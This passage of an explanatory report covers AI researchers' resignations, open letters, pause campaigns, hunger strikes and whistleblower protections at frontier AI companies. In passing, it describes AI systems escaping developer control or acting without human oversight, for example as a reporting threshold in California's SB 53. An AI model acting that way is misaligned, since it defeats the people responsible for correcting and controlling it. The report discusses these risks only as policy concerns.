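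The CSET figures are rough. Only 4% of the people invited took part, and the 42% represents 8 people out of 19. The 38% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, not counting any bias from who chose to reply. CSET removed references to defence from some invitations and saw no discernible difference in the response rate, which slightly eases the concern that the topic affected who replied. Zhang and colleagues had a higher response rate, 17%, but their respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, where few people would ever face the choice. Both surveys also predate ChatGPT and the 2026 dispute.

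People's statements about resigning are a poor guide to whether they will resign. About a dozen people resigned over Maven, while some 4,000 signed the letter, a ratio of roughly 0.3%. This is not quite comparable with the 31%, because Maven's software did not choose targets by itself, threatening to resign is easier than resigning, and Google gave way before more people had to decide. But the gap is so large that these differences probably don't fully explain it. In CSET's survey, which asked about milder projects, resigning was among the least popular responses. Among respondents who said they would protest, the most common choices were avoiding the project and raising concerns with a superior.

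### How companies make and sell AI

Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google began with a research paper. In 2020, when she co-led the company's ethical AI team, she, Emily Bender and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They warned about the energy used to train ever larger language models, the prejudices these models absorb from the web, and how easily readers mistake fluent text for understanding. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

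Gebru replied that she would arrange a date to leave unless Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper. Google said that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says that Google fired her. Her case is hard to classify as a withdrawal because, although she had offered to leave, she had not resigned that day and was still trying to negotiate. Dean, then head of AI research, told staff that the paper had ignored relevant work, such as research on making models more efficient.

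Suchir Balaji, who helped collect training data for GPT-4, objected to how OpenAI got its data. He left the company in August 2024 after nearly four years, and in October he told The New York Times that it was breaking copyright law. The American doctrine of fair use allows some copying without the owner's permission, and courts consider factors including whether the copy harms the market for the original. In an essay on his website, Balaji argued that ChatGPT does harm that market, because people read its answers instead of visiting the sites it was trained on. One of his examples was Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, which lost traffic after ChatGPT appeared.

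OpenAI replied that fair use protects training on publicly available data. The lost traffic supports Balaji's claim that chatbots replace websites, but it is weaker evidence for the legal claim, since a chatbot can also draw readers away with facts that nobody owns. Balaji died that November, before he could give evidence in the lawsuits against OpenAI.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 when the company began putting advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig compared the company to Facebook and argued that its new business "creates strong incentives to override its own rules", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. Users had told the chatbot things they would not tell an advertiser. She was making a prediction about incentives, and did not accuse OpenAI of having broken its promises or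 call advertising wrong in itself. In The New York Times, she suggested alternatives, such as charging businesses more to fund free access, or giving an independent body real power over how the company used people's conversations.

### When different terms are enough

An employer can settle many objections to use with a contract term or a transfer to another team, but an employee who fears the technology itself has little to negotiate over except the pace of the work. Hitzig might have stayed at OpenAI if it had paid for ChatGPT another way, and licences from copyright owners would have met Balaji's legal objection. Coxon could not have offered Anthropic similar terms, because someone who fears loss of control would accept only a superintelligence that people can reliably correct, and nobody knows how to build one.

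Such a settlement lasts only as long as the employer keeps to it, and Google's prohibition on weapons lasted less than seven years. Staff also need a way to check whether a customer respects the terms, which is why classified networks mattered so much to the signers of the April letter. Even without military secrecy, most CSET respondents did not usually know who funded their projects.

General-purpose models also make transfers less useful. In 2018 a Google engineer who disliked Maven could work on something else, because Maven was a separate piece of software. By 2026 the Pentagon was buying access to Gemini, the same model Google sells to everyone, so anyone who improved Gemini's reasoning or its ability to read images also improved it for the military. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan worried about this. A union could win its members the right to refuse a drone project, but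 it is hard to see how they could work on a general model and refuse to work for one of its customers.

An objection to how a technology is used can grow into an objection to the technology itself. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasted Liguori with researchers who had quit over speculative fears, but Liguori's resignation letter objected to much more than two contracts. She no longer believed that the company's technology would do more good than harm, and she called racing to deploy AI agents in today's society "a terrible idea". Ending Nimbus might have satisfied her in 2025, but by the time she left, ending both Nimbus and the Pentagon deal probably would not have been enough.

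## Open letters, protests and campaigns to slow or stop development

Turner and Liguori could each stop helping Google by leaving. But people who think building the systems is itself dangerous need every developer to slow down, and a single resignation cannot achieve that. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have tried to slow or stop development through open letters, street protests, hunger strikes and proposals for a treaty.

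The five best-known open statements on AI differ greatly in what they ask for and whom they ask. Only the letter of March 2023 asked companies to pause, though people often remember the letters as a series of calls to pause AI.

| Statement | What the signers ask | Of whom | For how long | When development could resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs, or governments if the labs refuse | At least six months | Once people are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable |
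| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make reducing the risk a global priority | Nobody in particular | No period | Nothing stops |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Nobody named, though only governments could do it | Indefinitely | After broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Support the building of tools to control the pace of automated AI development | The US government | No period | Nothing stops |
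| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | Reject the company's attempt to gain power | Readers in general | No period | No condition given |

The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the May 2023 statement, and Anthropic's chief executive also signed the July 2026 statement. Neither statement contains any request to companies.

### The statements of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Later that month, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The open letter was published by a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale dangers from technology. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the labs would not agree. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

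According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause covered only new training runs at the few companies able to carry them out. Products already on sale and most AI research could continue. The institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure of a model's power. OpenAI had not disclosed that figure for GPT-4, so outsiders did not know the exact limit.

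Academics played a large part. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, advised the institute's staff on the wording, and the institute counted more than 1,500 professors among the signers. Few signers worked at the companies that would have had to stop, though The Decoder identified three researchers from DeepMind. The list was unreliable at first because the letter leaked early and people maliciously added the names of others who had never signed.

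"Pause Giant AI Experiments" was vague about how the pause would end. It said that developers should build powerful systems only once "we" were confident about the effects, but didn't specify who would decide. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, cited the recombinant DNA pause as a precedent. But the biologists behind that pause had listed particular experiments, and had a public funder to enforce the later rules.

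Two months later, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (Center for AI Safety, 2023). It asked only that the world make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS explained that people found it difficult to voice their worst fears about AI, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared them. A worry is common knowledge when each person knows that the others have it too, and knows that the others know. Researchers who think they are alone in a worry may keep quiet even if most of their colleagues share it.

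Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei could sign the one-sentence statement on extinction risk because it did not commit them to slowing down or forgoing larger models. This made it weak as policy, but their signatures made it hard to claim that only outsiders took extinction seriously.

### A prohibition with two conditions

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a much stronger demand, for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported the project (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The signers included Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Prince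 Harry, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. More than 50,000 people had signed by November (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #65*).

Russell denied that the prohibition was a ban, and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In principle he is right, since a developer who met the conditions could go ahead. But the prohibition would work as a ban until the conditions were met. Nobody yet knows how to meet the first condition, and researchers' estimates of the danger vary so widely that a broad consensus could take decades.

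Public support is also hard to establish. As part of its campaign, the institute released a poll in which 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while only 5% supported the current, unregulated development. The poll's connection to the campaign is a reason for some caution. The signers also don't specify which countries' publics would have to agree, or how anyone would measure their support.

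"Superintelligence" has two meanings in this campaign. Hardin defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement's preamble, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes systems that significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. An AI system could meet Hardin's definition years before it met the preamble's, so the definition used affects when a company would have to stop. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem in their proposed agreement by limiting computation instead, though their limit is so low that it would probably also restrict some harmless systems.

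### What company employees asked for

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools". For these tools to slow AI development, they would have to be built and somebody would have to decide to use them. The statement doesn't specify who would decide, when, or on what evidence. It says only that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time".

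The request is also limited to automated AI development, so it doesn't cover autonomous weapons, job losses or the chatbots already on sale. To "pace" something can mean to slow it down or to hold it to a steady speed, so people who want different things can sign.

Some headlines presented the AI employees' appeal as a call for a slowdown. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, began by reporting that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, more accurately called it "not a call to stop", and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* made the same point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause", according to Nolan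 (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

Wildeford's summary does not fit every signatory. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote alongside his signature, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone wants the option of slowing down, but not that they want to slow down now.

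The number of signatures rose after publication. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, saved a copy of the list on 28 July, the day of publication, when it had 1,134 entries. The statement's website later showed 1,171. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) gave 1,273 on 30 July, and Fortune reported more than 1,300 in September.

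On the first day, 533 of the signers worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic's workforce had grown to more than 5,000 by November, so roughly a tenth of its staff signed that day. The share at Google must have been far smaller.

### Why senior staff could sign

Many of the signers were senior managers, including Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his counterpart at Meta, Shengjia Zhao. They could sign and keep their jobs mainly because their employers agreed, or at least did not object. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, and that OpenAI, according to Altman, had helped word the employees' statement. Both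 companies officially endorsed the statement.

The wording made this easy, because the signers blame competition for the problem and do not accuse any company of misconduct, reveal a secret or ask anyone to stop work. By contrast, the Right to Warn letter of June 2024 criticised AI companies' secrecy, and the current OpenAI employees who signed it stayed anonymous. Even in July 2026, 267 of the first 1,134 signers kept their names off the public list. Some may have had less supportive managers, and others may have disliked publicity.

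Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if they all slowed down. Each company would therefore gain by breaking a promise to slow down unless it faced a penalty for doing so.

But many signers fear that uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, including whoever wins the race. For them, racing alone might score only 2. Each company would then prefer to slow down if it knew the other would, and would race only for fear of being left behind. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and the companies might be able to solve it just by reliably checking on each other. In a true prisoner's dilemma, somebody also has to punish cheating. The employees ask for both technical and governance tools, but they don't establish which of the two problems the companies face.

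In September 2026, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws appealed directly to AI companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing AI development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

### The statement against Anthropic

Amodei had supported pacing, but his company was the target of the next campaign. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers declare that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* that CAIS accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. CAIS also accuses the company of dropping in February its unilateral commitments to pause, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

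The signers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. They single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation to advance its business and political aims. That is mostly a charge of hypocrisy. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, made a stronger one when he told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic replied that it was trying to get companies to compete on safety.

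About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and more than 1,000 by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). They include Nobel laureates, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Thomas Dietterich, who had objected to the AI Impacts survey's focus on catastrophe, also signed. The signatories all oppose one company gaining so much power, though they can't all be worried about extinction.

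The coalition is so broad that it is hard to dismiss as one faction with a grievance, but it would struggle to agree on a policy. The signers ask people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power. Readers could do that by refusing its shares, job offers or advice on regulation, but the signers recommend none of these. Unlike the researchers who boycotted KAIST, they also don't name a change that would satisfy them. A few signers also have a commercial interest. For example, Igor Babuschkin runs his own AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face.

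On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, another term for automated AI research. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned ten weeks earlier, spoke to the crowd.

### PauseAI, Stop AI and the hunger strikes

Many regular protesters have never worked at an AI company. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023, and Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, founded PauseAI US. The group wants an international treaty to stop training the most powerful general AI systems, with no fixed end date, until developers can show that these systems are safe and the public has democratic control over them.

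PauseAI's volunteers keep to legal protest and lobbying. In August 2025, about 60 British parliamentarians signed its letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety promise, because the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of the safety tests. This was a much smaller demand than a pause, and a single company could meet it. AI researchers mostly contribute credibility to the campaign. Its volunteers have no inside knowledge of frontier AI companies, so it relies on expert surveys, scientists' warnings and statements by people who have resigned.

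Stop AI is smaller and more radical than PauseAI. It wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and its members practise civil disobedience. Police have arrested some of them for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. A permanent ban would apply even if the technology were proved safe, so the demand makes most sense for someone who objects to the technology's purpose, as Rotblat objected to the bomb. PauseAI objects to a danger, so better science could in principle satisfy it.

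In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began another outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi stopped for medical reasons after about a week, and Sheremet stopped after just over two weeks. Reichstadter's strike lasted 30 days.

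Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop taking part in the AI race. Trazzi made a much smaller demand, that Hassabis publicly commit DeepMind to stop developing frontier models if the other major companies agreed to do the same. This commitment would have bound DeepMind only if its rivals made it too, and it would have been some evidence that the company was racing only because others were. Hassabis did not make it during the strike.

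CAIS has since tried to reach people who would not read a letter from scientists. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of its Team Human campaign, which asks for an international agreement to slow AI down. According to Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, the creators who lead the campaign have more than 300 million subscribers combined, and CAIS will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Researchers feature in the campaign mainly as the experts whose warnings the creators repeat.

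### From alignment research to arguing for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the clearest case of researchers becoming campaigners. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, and for many years its staff did mathematical research on how to make a very capable AI system pursue the right goals. By the end of 2020, its leaders had lost confidence in the main line of research they had begun in 2017.

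Yudkowsky did not sign the March 2023 pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. In Time magazine, he argued for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing an illegal data centre. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. They thought campaigning for a halt was a better use of their efforts, although governments were unlikely to agree to one. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that makes their case to the public.

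MIRI cut back its alignment research mainly because it expected the work to be too slow. This is unusual, since most people who leave a research area over expected harm fear that their own work adds to it. MIRI still employs researchers. Scher and colleagues have moved from aligning a superintelligence to preventing anyone from building one, and they study how governments could limit and monitor computation. The institute would accept development resuming once people knew how to do it safely, which could take decades.

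The failure of MIRI's approach is some evidence that alignment is hard, but only weak evidence that every other approach will fail before superintelligence arrives. MIRI's research was far more theoretical than the experiments that companies now run on real models.

### Present harms and marketing

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on *Stochastic Parrots* answered the March 2023 letter within days. They argued that talk of powerful "digital minds" distracts from harms companies already cause, such as exploiting workers and reproducing prejudice. They said it also makes the companies look good by exaggerating what their products can do. They wanted rules on transparency and accountability instead.

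The Future of Life Institute replied that it was concerned about both, and cited its support for the European Union's AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons. One organisation can work on both, but politicians and the public might still neglect one for the other. In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the public's reaction in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential threats made people worry more about those threats, but no less about present harms. The experiments could not show whether the two concerns compete for research money or for legislators' time.

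Part of the disagreement is about what to examine. *Measuring the Machine* contrasts evaluations that treat a model as an isolated predictor with ones that include the people and institutions around it. Under the second approach, a warning about what a model might do by itself leaves out the company that built it and the people who use it.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks Anthropic has always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on ordinary harms such as chatbot errors. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she accuses the company of having used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. CAIS makes nearly the same accusation, even though its own concern is that Anthropic takes too many catastrophic risks.

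One way to test the marketing charge is to ask what a statement would require its signatories to give up. The chief executives who signed the May 2023 sentence gave up nothing and may have looked more responsible. *Pacing the Frontier* has not yet required the companies to give up anything, and a company in the lead might welcome a limit that kept its rivals from catching up. The marketing charge fits the October 2025 prohibition poorly, because it would stop the companies from building a product that several of them are pursuing.

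Restrictions can also unintentionally help established companies. If every large training run needed government approval, a company with lawyers and a safety team could obtain it more easily than a newcomer. A complete halt would instead favour today's leaders, who would still be selling the most capable models anyone was allowed to make.

### Verification and rivals

If nobody can verify a pause, it favours whoever cheats. Supporters usually reply that frontier training is hard to hide because it needs huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Few companies can make these chips, so governments could track the chips and inspect the data centres that use them. Some of the experts in Nolan's July article suggest an agreement like those on nuclear weapons, in which each side accepts limits and checks that the other keeps to them.

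This reply works best for a ban on large training runs. Automated AI research, which the company employees want to pace, is harder to detect from outside. A company can use the same chips to serve customers and to run automated research, so an inspector would have to know what the chips were doing. Researchers have proposed indirect measures, such as how a company's research staff spend their time and how it divides its research budget between people and computers, but the company itself would have to supply those figures. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so any fixed limit on computation weakens over time.

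In 2023 the Future of Life Institute dismissed the fear that rivals would catch up during a pause, arguing that six months was too short. That was not a good reply even then, because the signers had asked for *at least* six months and the institute admitted that the necessary coordination would take longer. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that the American lead over China was only about six months.

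The institute also argued that nobody wins by building a system that nobody can control. This is a strong argument for people who already expect to lose control of the system, but a government that considers the risk small will still see a reason to race.

A company that stops alone may fall behind without making the world much safer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which companies loosen their safety commitments to keep up, which speeds up AI development and gives each company more reason to loosen them again. This is a better argument for a joint agreement than for stopping alone, and PauseAI, MIRI and Team Human all ask for an international agreement.

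### The cost of waiting

A slowdown would have costs even if everyone kept to it. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a record third of American wealth is in shares. A sudden halt could therefore hurt people outside the industry.

The greater loss might be in medicine and science. Supporters of the October 2025 statement answer that people can get better medicines without superintelligence by building controllable tools for particular problems. This is convincing for programs that predict protein shapes, but less so if the best cures would come from AI systems that can plan and carry out research on their own, because the same ability could let them improve AI.

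Whether a halt is worthwhile depends partly on its length, as a rough calculation shows. If advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, a one-year delay would mean 10 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, that delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. A 30-year delay would have to cut it by more than 3.75 points. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and expects a long halt to remove nearly all of it could therefore accept 30 years, while someone who puts it at 1% could accept no more than eight, even if the halt removed the risk entirely.

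These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that waiting makes AI safer. Amodei doubts that it would have done so in 2023. A badly designed halt could increase the risk by giving the lead to a less careful developer. Anyone who wants a long halt therefore has to explain what researchers would do with the time. The March 2023 letter at least proposed that they write shared safety rules, whereas the October 2025 statement gives conditions for ending the prohibition but no plan for meeting them.

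## What it costs to leave or speak out

Employees who criticise their AI company may lose money, a visa or a career, and may have signed a contract forbidding it, while campaigners who have never worked at such a company can speak freely. These risks vary so much between employees that two colleagues with the same fears about AI may not be equally able to act on them.

### Pay in shares

Frontier AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, such as shares. Median pay for Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, according to self-reported figures cited in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026).

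A company typically promises employees shares when it hires them, then transfers ownership in instalments, a process called vesting. Anyone who leaves forfeits any shares that have not yet vested. Jacob Coxon told Axios that Anthropic employees have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, and he left two months short of that.

Suppose a researcher joins a company that promises her $1.2 million in shares over four years. The first eighth, worth $150,000, vests after six months, and the rest vests monthly. If she resigns after four months, she gets nothing, although she has done two-thirds of the work for the first instalment. Staying two more months would earn her $75,000 a month on top of her salary. She would also lose the other $1.05 million by resigning, but she would have had to work another three and a half years for that, and another employer might pay her as much. If the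 share price had tripled since she joined, the first instalment alone would be worth $450,000.

She could easily persuade herself that waiting two months would make no difference to the world. But once her shares start vesting every month, each new instalment gives her the same reason to wait.

Vested shares belong to the employee but may be hard to sell. A private company's shares have no open market, so staff often have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy some of their shares. The company controls these sales, which gives it leverage over people who have already earned their shares. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 should eventually let its staff sell without waiting for a tender offer, though newly listed companies usually make employees wait some months before selling.

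### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed people leaving the company to sign an agreement that barred them indefinitely from criticising it, even on the basis of publicly known facts (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). Anyone who did not sign within 60 days risked losing their vested equity. The agreement also forbade people to mention that it existed, so those who signed could not explain their silence.

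Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement when he left in April 2024. He risked about $2 million in vested equity, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns. He disclosed his decision on LessWrong, and in May the news site Vox reported what the agreements said.

OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Sam Altman wrote that he was embarrassed and had not known about them. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity. He may have signed them without noticing that clause, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew.

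Altman also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat against people who give in to it. AIWI cites a LessWrong post's count of more than 500 former employees bound by such agreements, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. Many more were probably released, since OpenAI wrote to former staff to free them from the agreements and few had any reason to announce it.

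In July, insiders made a related complaint that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* OpenAI replied that it had never tried to prevent such reports.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo and six others signed by name, and the other six stayed anonymous. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

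1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and do not take away vested pay in retaliation for it.
2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

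The last is the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would judge for themselves when the other channels had failed. The signers tried to limit this risk by agreeing that people should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed.

Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. A researcher who leaves for a rival could take a training method that was expensive to develop. Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors, and OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* also counts trade secrets as a legitimate interest that legislators must weigh. Secrecy can also protect the public, because a detailed account of how to get around a model's safeguards would help the people those safeguards are meant to stop.

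But none of this justifies OpenAI's old terms. A company can protect its training methods with a confidentiality agreement and still let former employees say that its published safety plan is inadequate, since that reveals no secret.

### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower law protects people who report that their employer has broken the law, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that its new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get round, and misrepresents the test results in public. In 2025, Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether any of this was illegal. They also doubted that an employee who confidentially reported it to the government would have any legal remedy if the company fired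 them.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, would change part of that answer because it forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee of a covered company could therefore report the misrepresented tests as a violation. Weak safeguards would be harder to report. The table compares SB 53 with California's older law, the European Union's rules and a bill in the US Congress.

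| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | Breaches of the law | Government, or someone at the company with authority |
| SB 53's additional protection | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers, even if legal, and breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or someone at the company with authority |
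| EU whistleblowing directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors and others who work with the company | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company or authorities, and in some cases the public |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Substantial and specific dangers, and breaches of federal law | The company, regulators, law enforcement or Congress |

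### What SB 53 leaves out

SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting a danger that breaks no law. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also be helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

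An employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 would have needed reason to believe the damage could reach this threshold. By contrast, New York's whistleblower law can cover a danger to even one person, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

SB 53 also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so its protection for reporting dangers would probably not have covered Alex Turner's objection to Google's military contract. It would not cover warnings about the slow loss of human influence either, because no single incident causes that loss.

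It is also unclear who counts as responsible for handling safety risks. LawAI thinks a court could include most people whose work relates to AI safety, or only a small part of the safety team. Contractors get no protection, although companies often hire them to test models. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

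One of the law's stronger provisions bars frontier developers from making a contract that stops a protected employee from reporting. Another requires developers with revenue above $500 million to provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to whoever made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. This meets part of the Right to Warn signers' second demand. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, a negligible amount for a company of that size, but a dismissed employee can also sue for damages and ask a court to block the dismissal while the case continues.

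### Europe and the federal bill

The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and from 2026 it also covers reports of AI Act breaches. In November 2025, the EU opened a secure tool for reporting concerns about AI. Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects family members, which matters because couples often both work in the industry. But the directive may be little help to researchers in San Francisco, where many of the companies' staff are based.

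Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the proposals were still before Congress in August.

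The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades, so courts know how to interpret the phrase. A company that retaliated would have to reinstate the employee and pay double the lost wages. But Gitau and colleagues object that the bill covers a danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it. An employer could point to even a superficial response and argue that the employee had no protection.

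The bill also doesn't explicitly mention equity. Courts have disagreed about whether a dismissed employee can recover unvested shares, so someone who receives half their pay in equity would not know how much they could recover. Sayidali and colleagues think adding one sentence that names the removal of equity as a form of retaliation would fix this.

Their other main criticism is that the bill would cancel a silencing agreement only after someone had spoken. A worried employee may not know that the agreement is unenforceable, or may not want to spend years proving it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has a stricter rule that makes it illegal to impede reports to the agency, whether or not anyone stays silent. One company paid $18 million under this rule in the 2024 financial year. But the SEC has since given such cases less priority,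 according to the law firm Debevoise in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026).

Securities law may still help some AI staff. It protects employees of listed companies, now including Anthropic, who report fraud against shareholders. An employee who believed Anthropic had misled investors about its safety tests could therefore report it under protections that barely depend on AI law. The SEC can also pay an informant 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a large case, though it paid only $60 million in the 2025 financial year, far less than in earlier years. The federal AI bill offers no such awards, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

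None of these American measures is designed for a general public warning like Coxon's. Bullock and Arnold think the federal bill would probably not protect reports of highly speculative harms, and it would not cover disclosures to the media. It would help someone who took a particular test result to a regulator. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to also cover public disclosure when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent, as some other countries' laws do.

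### What companies tell their staff

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its agreements. Transformer reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish one too. OpenAI has since revised its policy after Anthropic took similar steps, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* (2026). When AIWI compared the companies in *AI Companies*, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had disclosed only that they have a policy. None of the six published how many reports it received or what happened to the people who made them.

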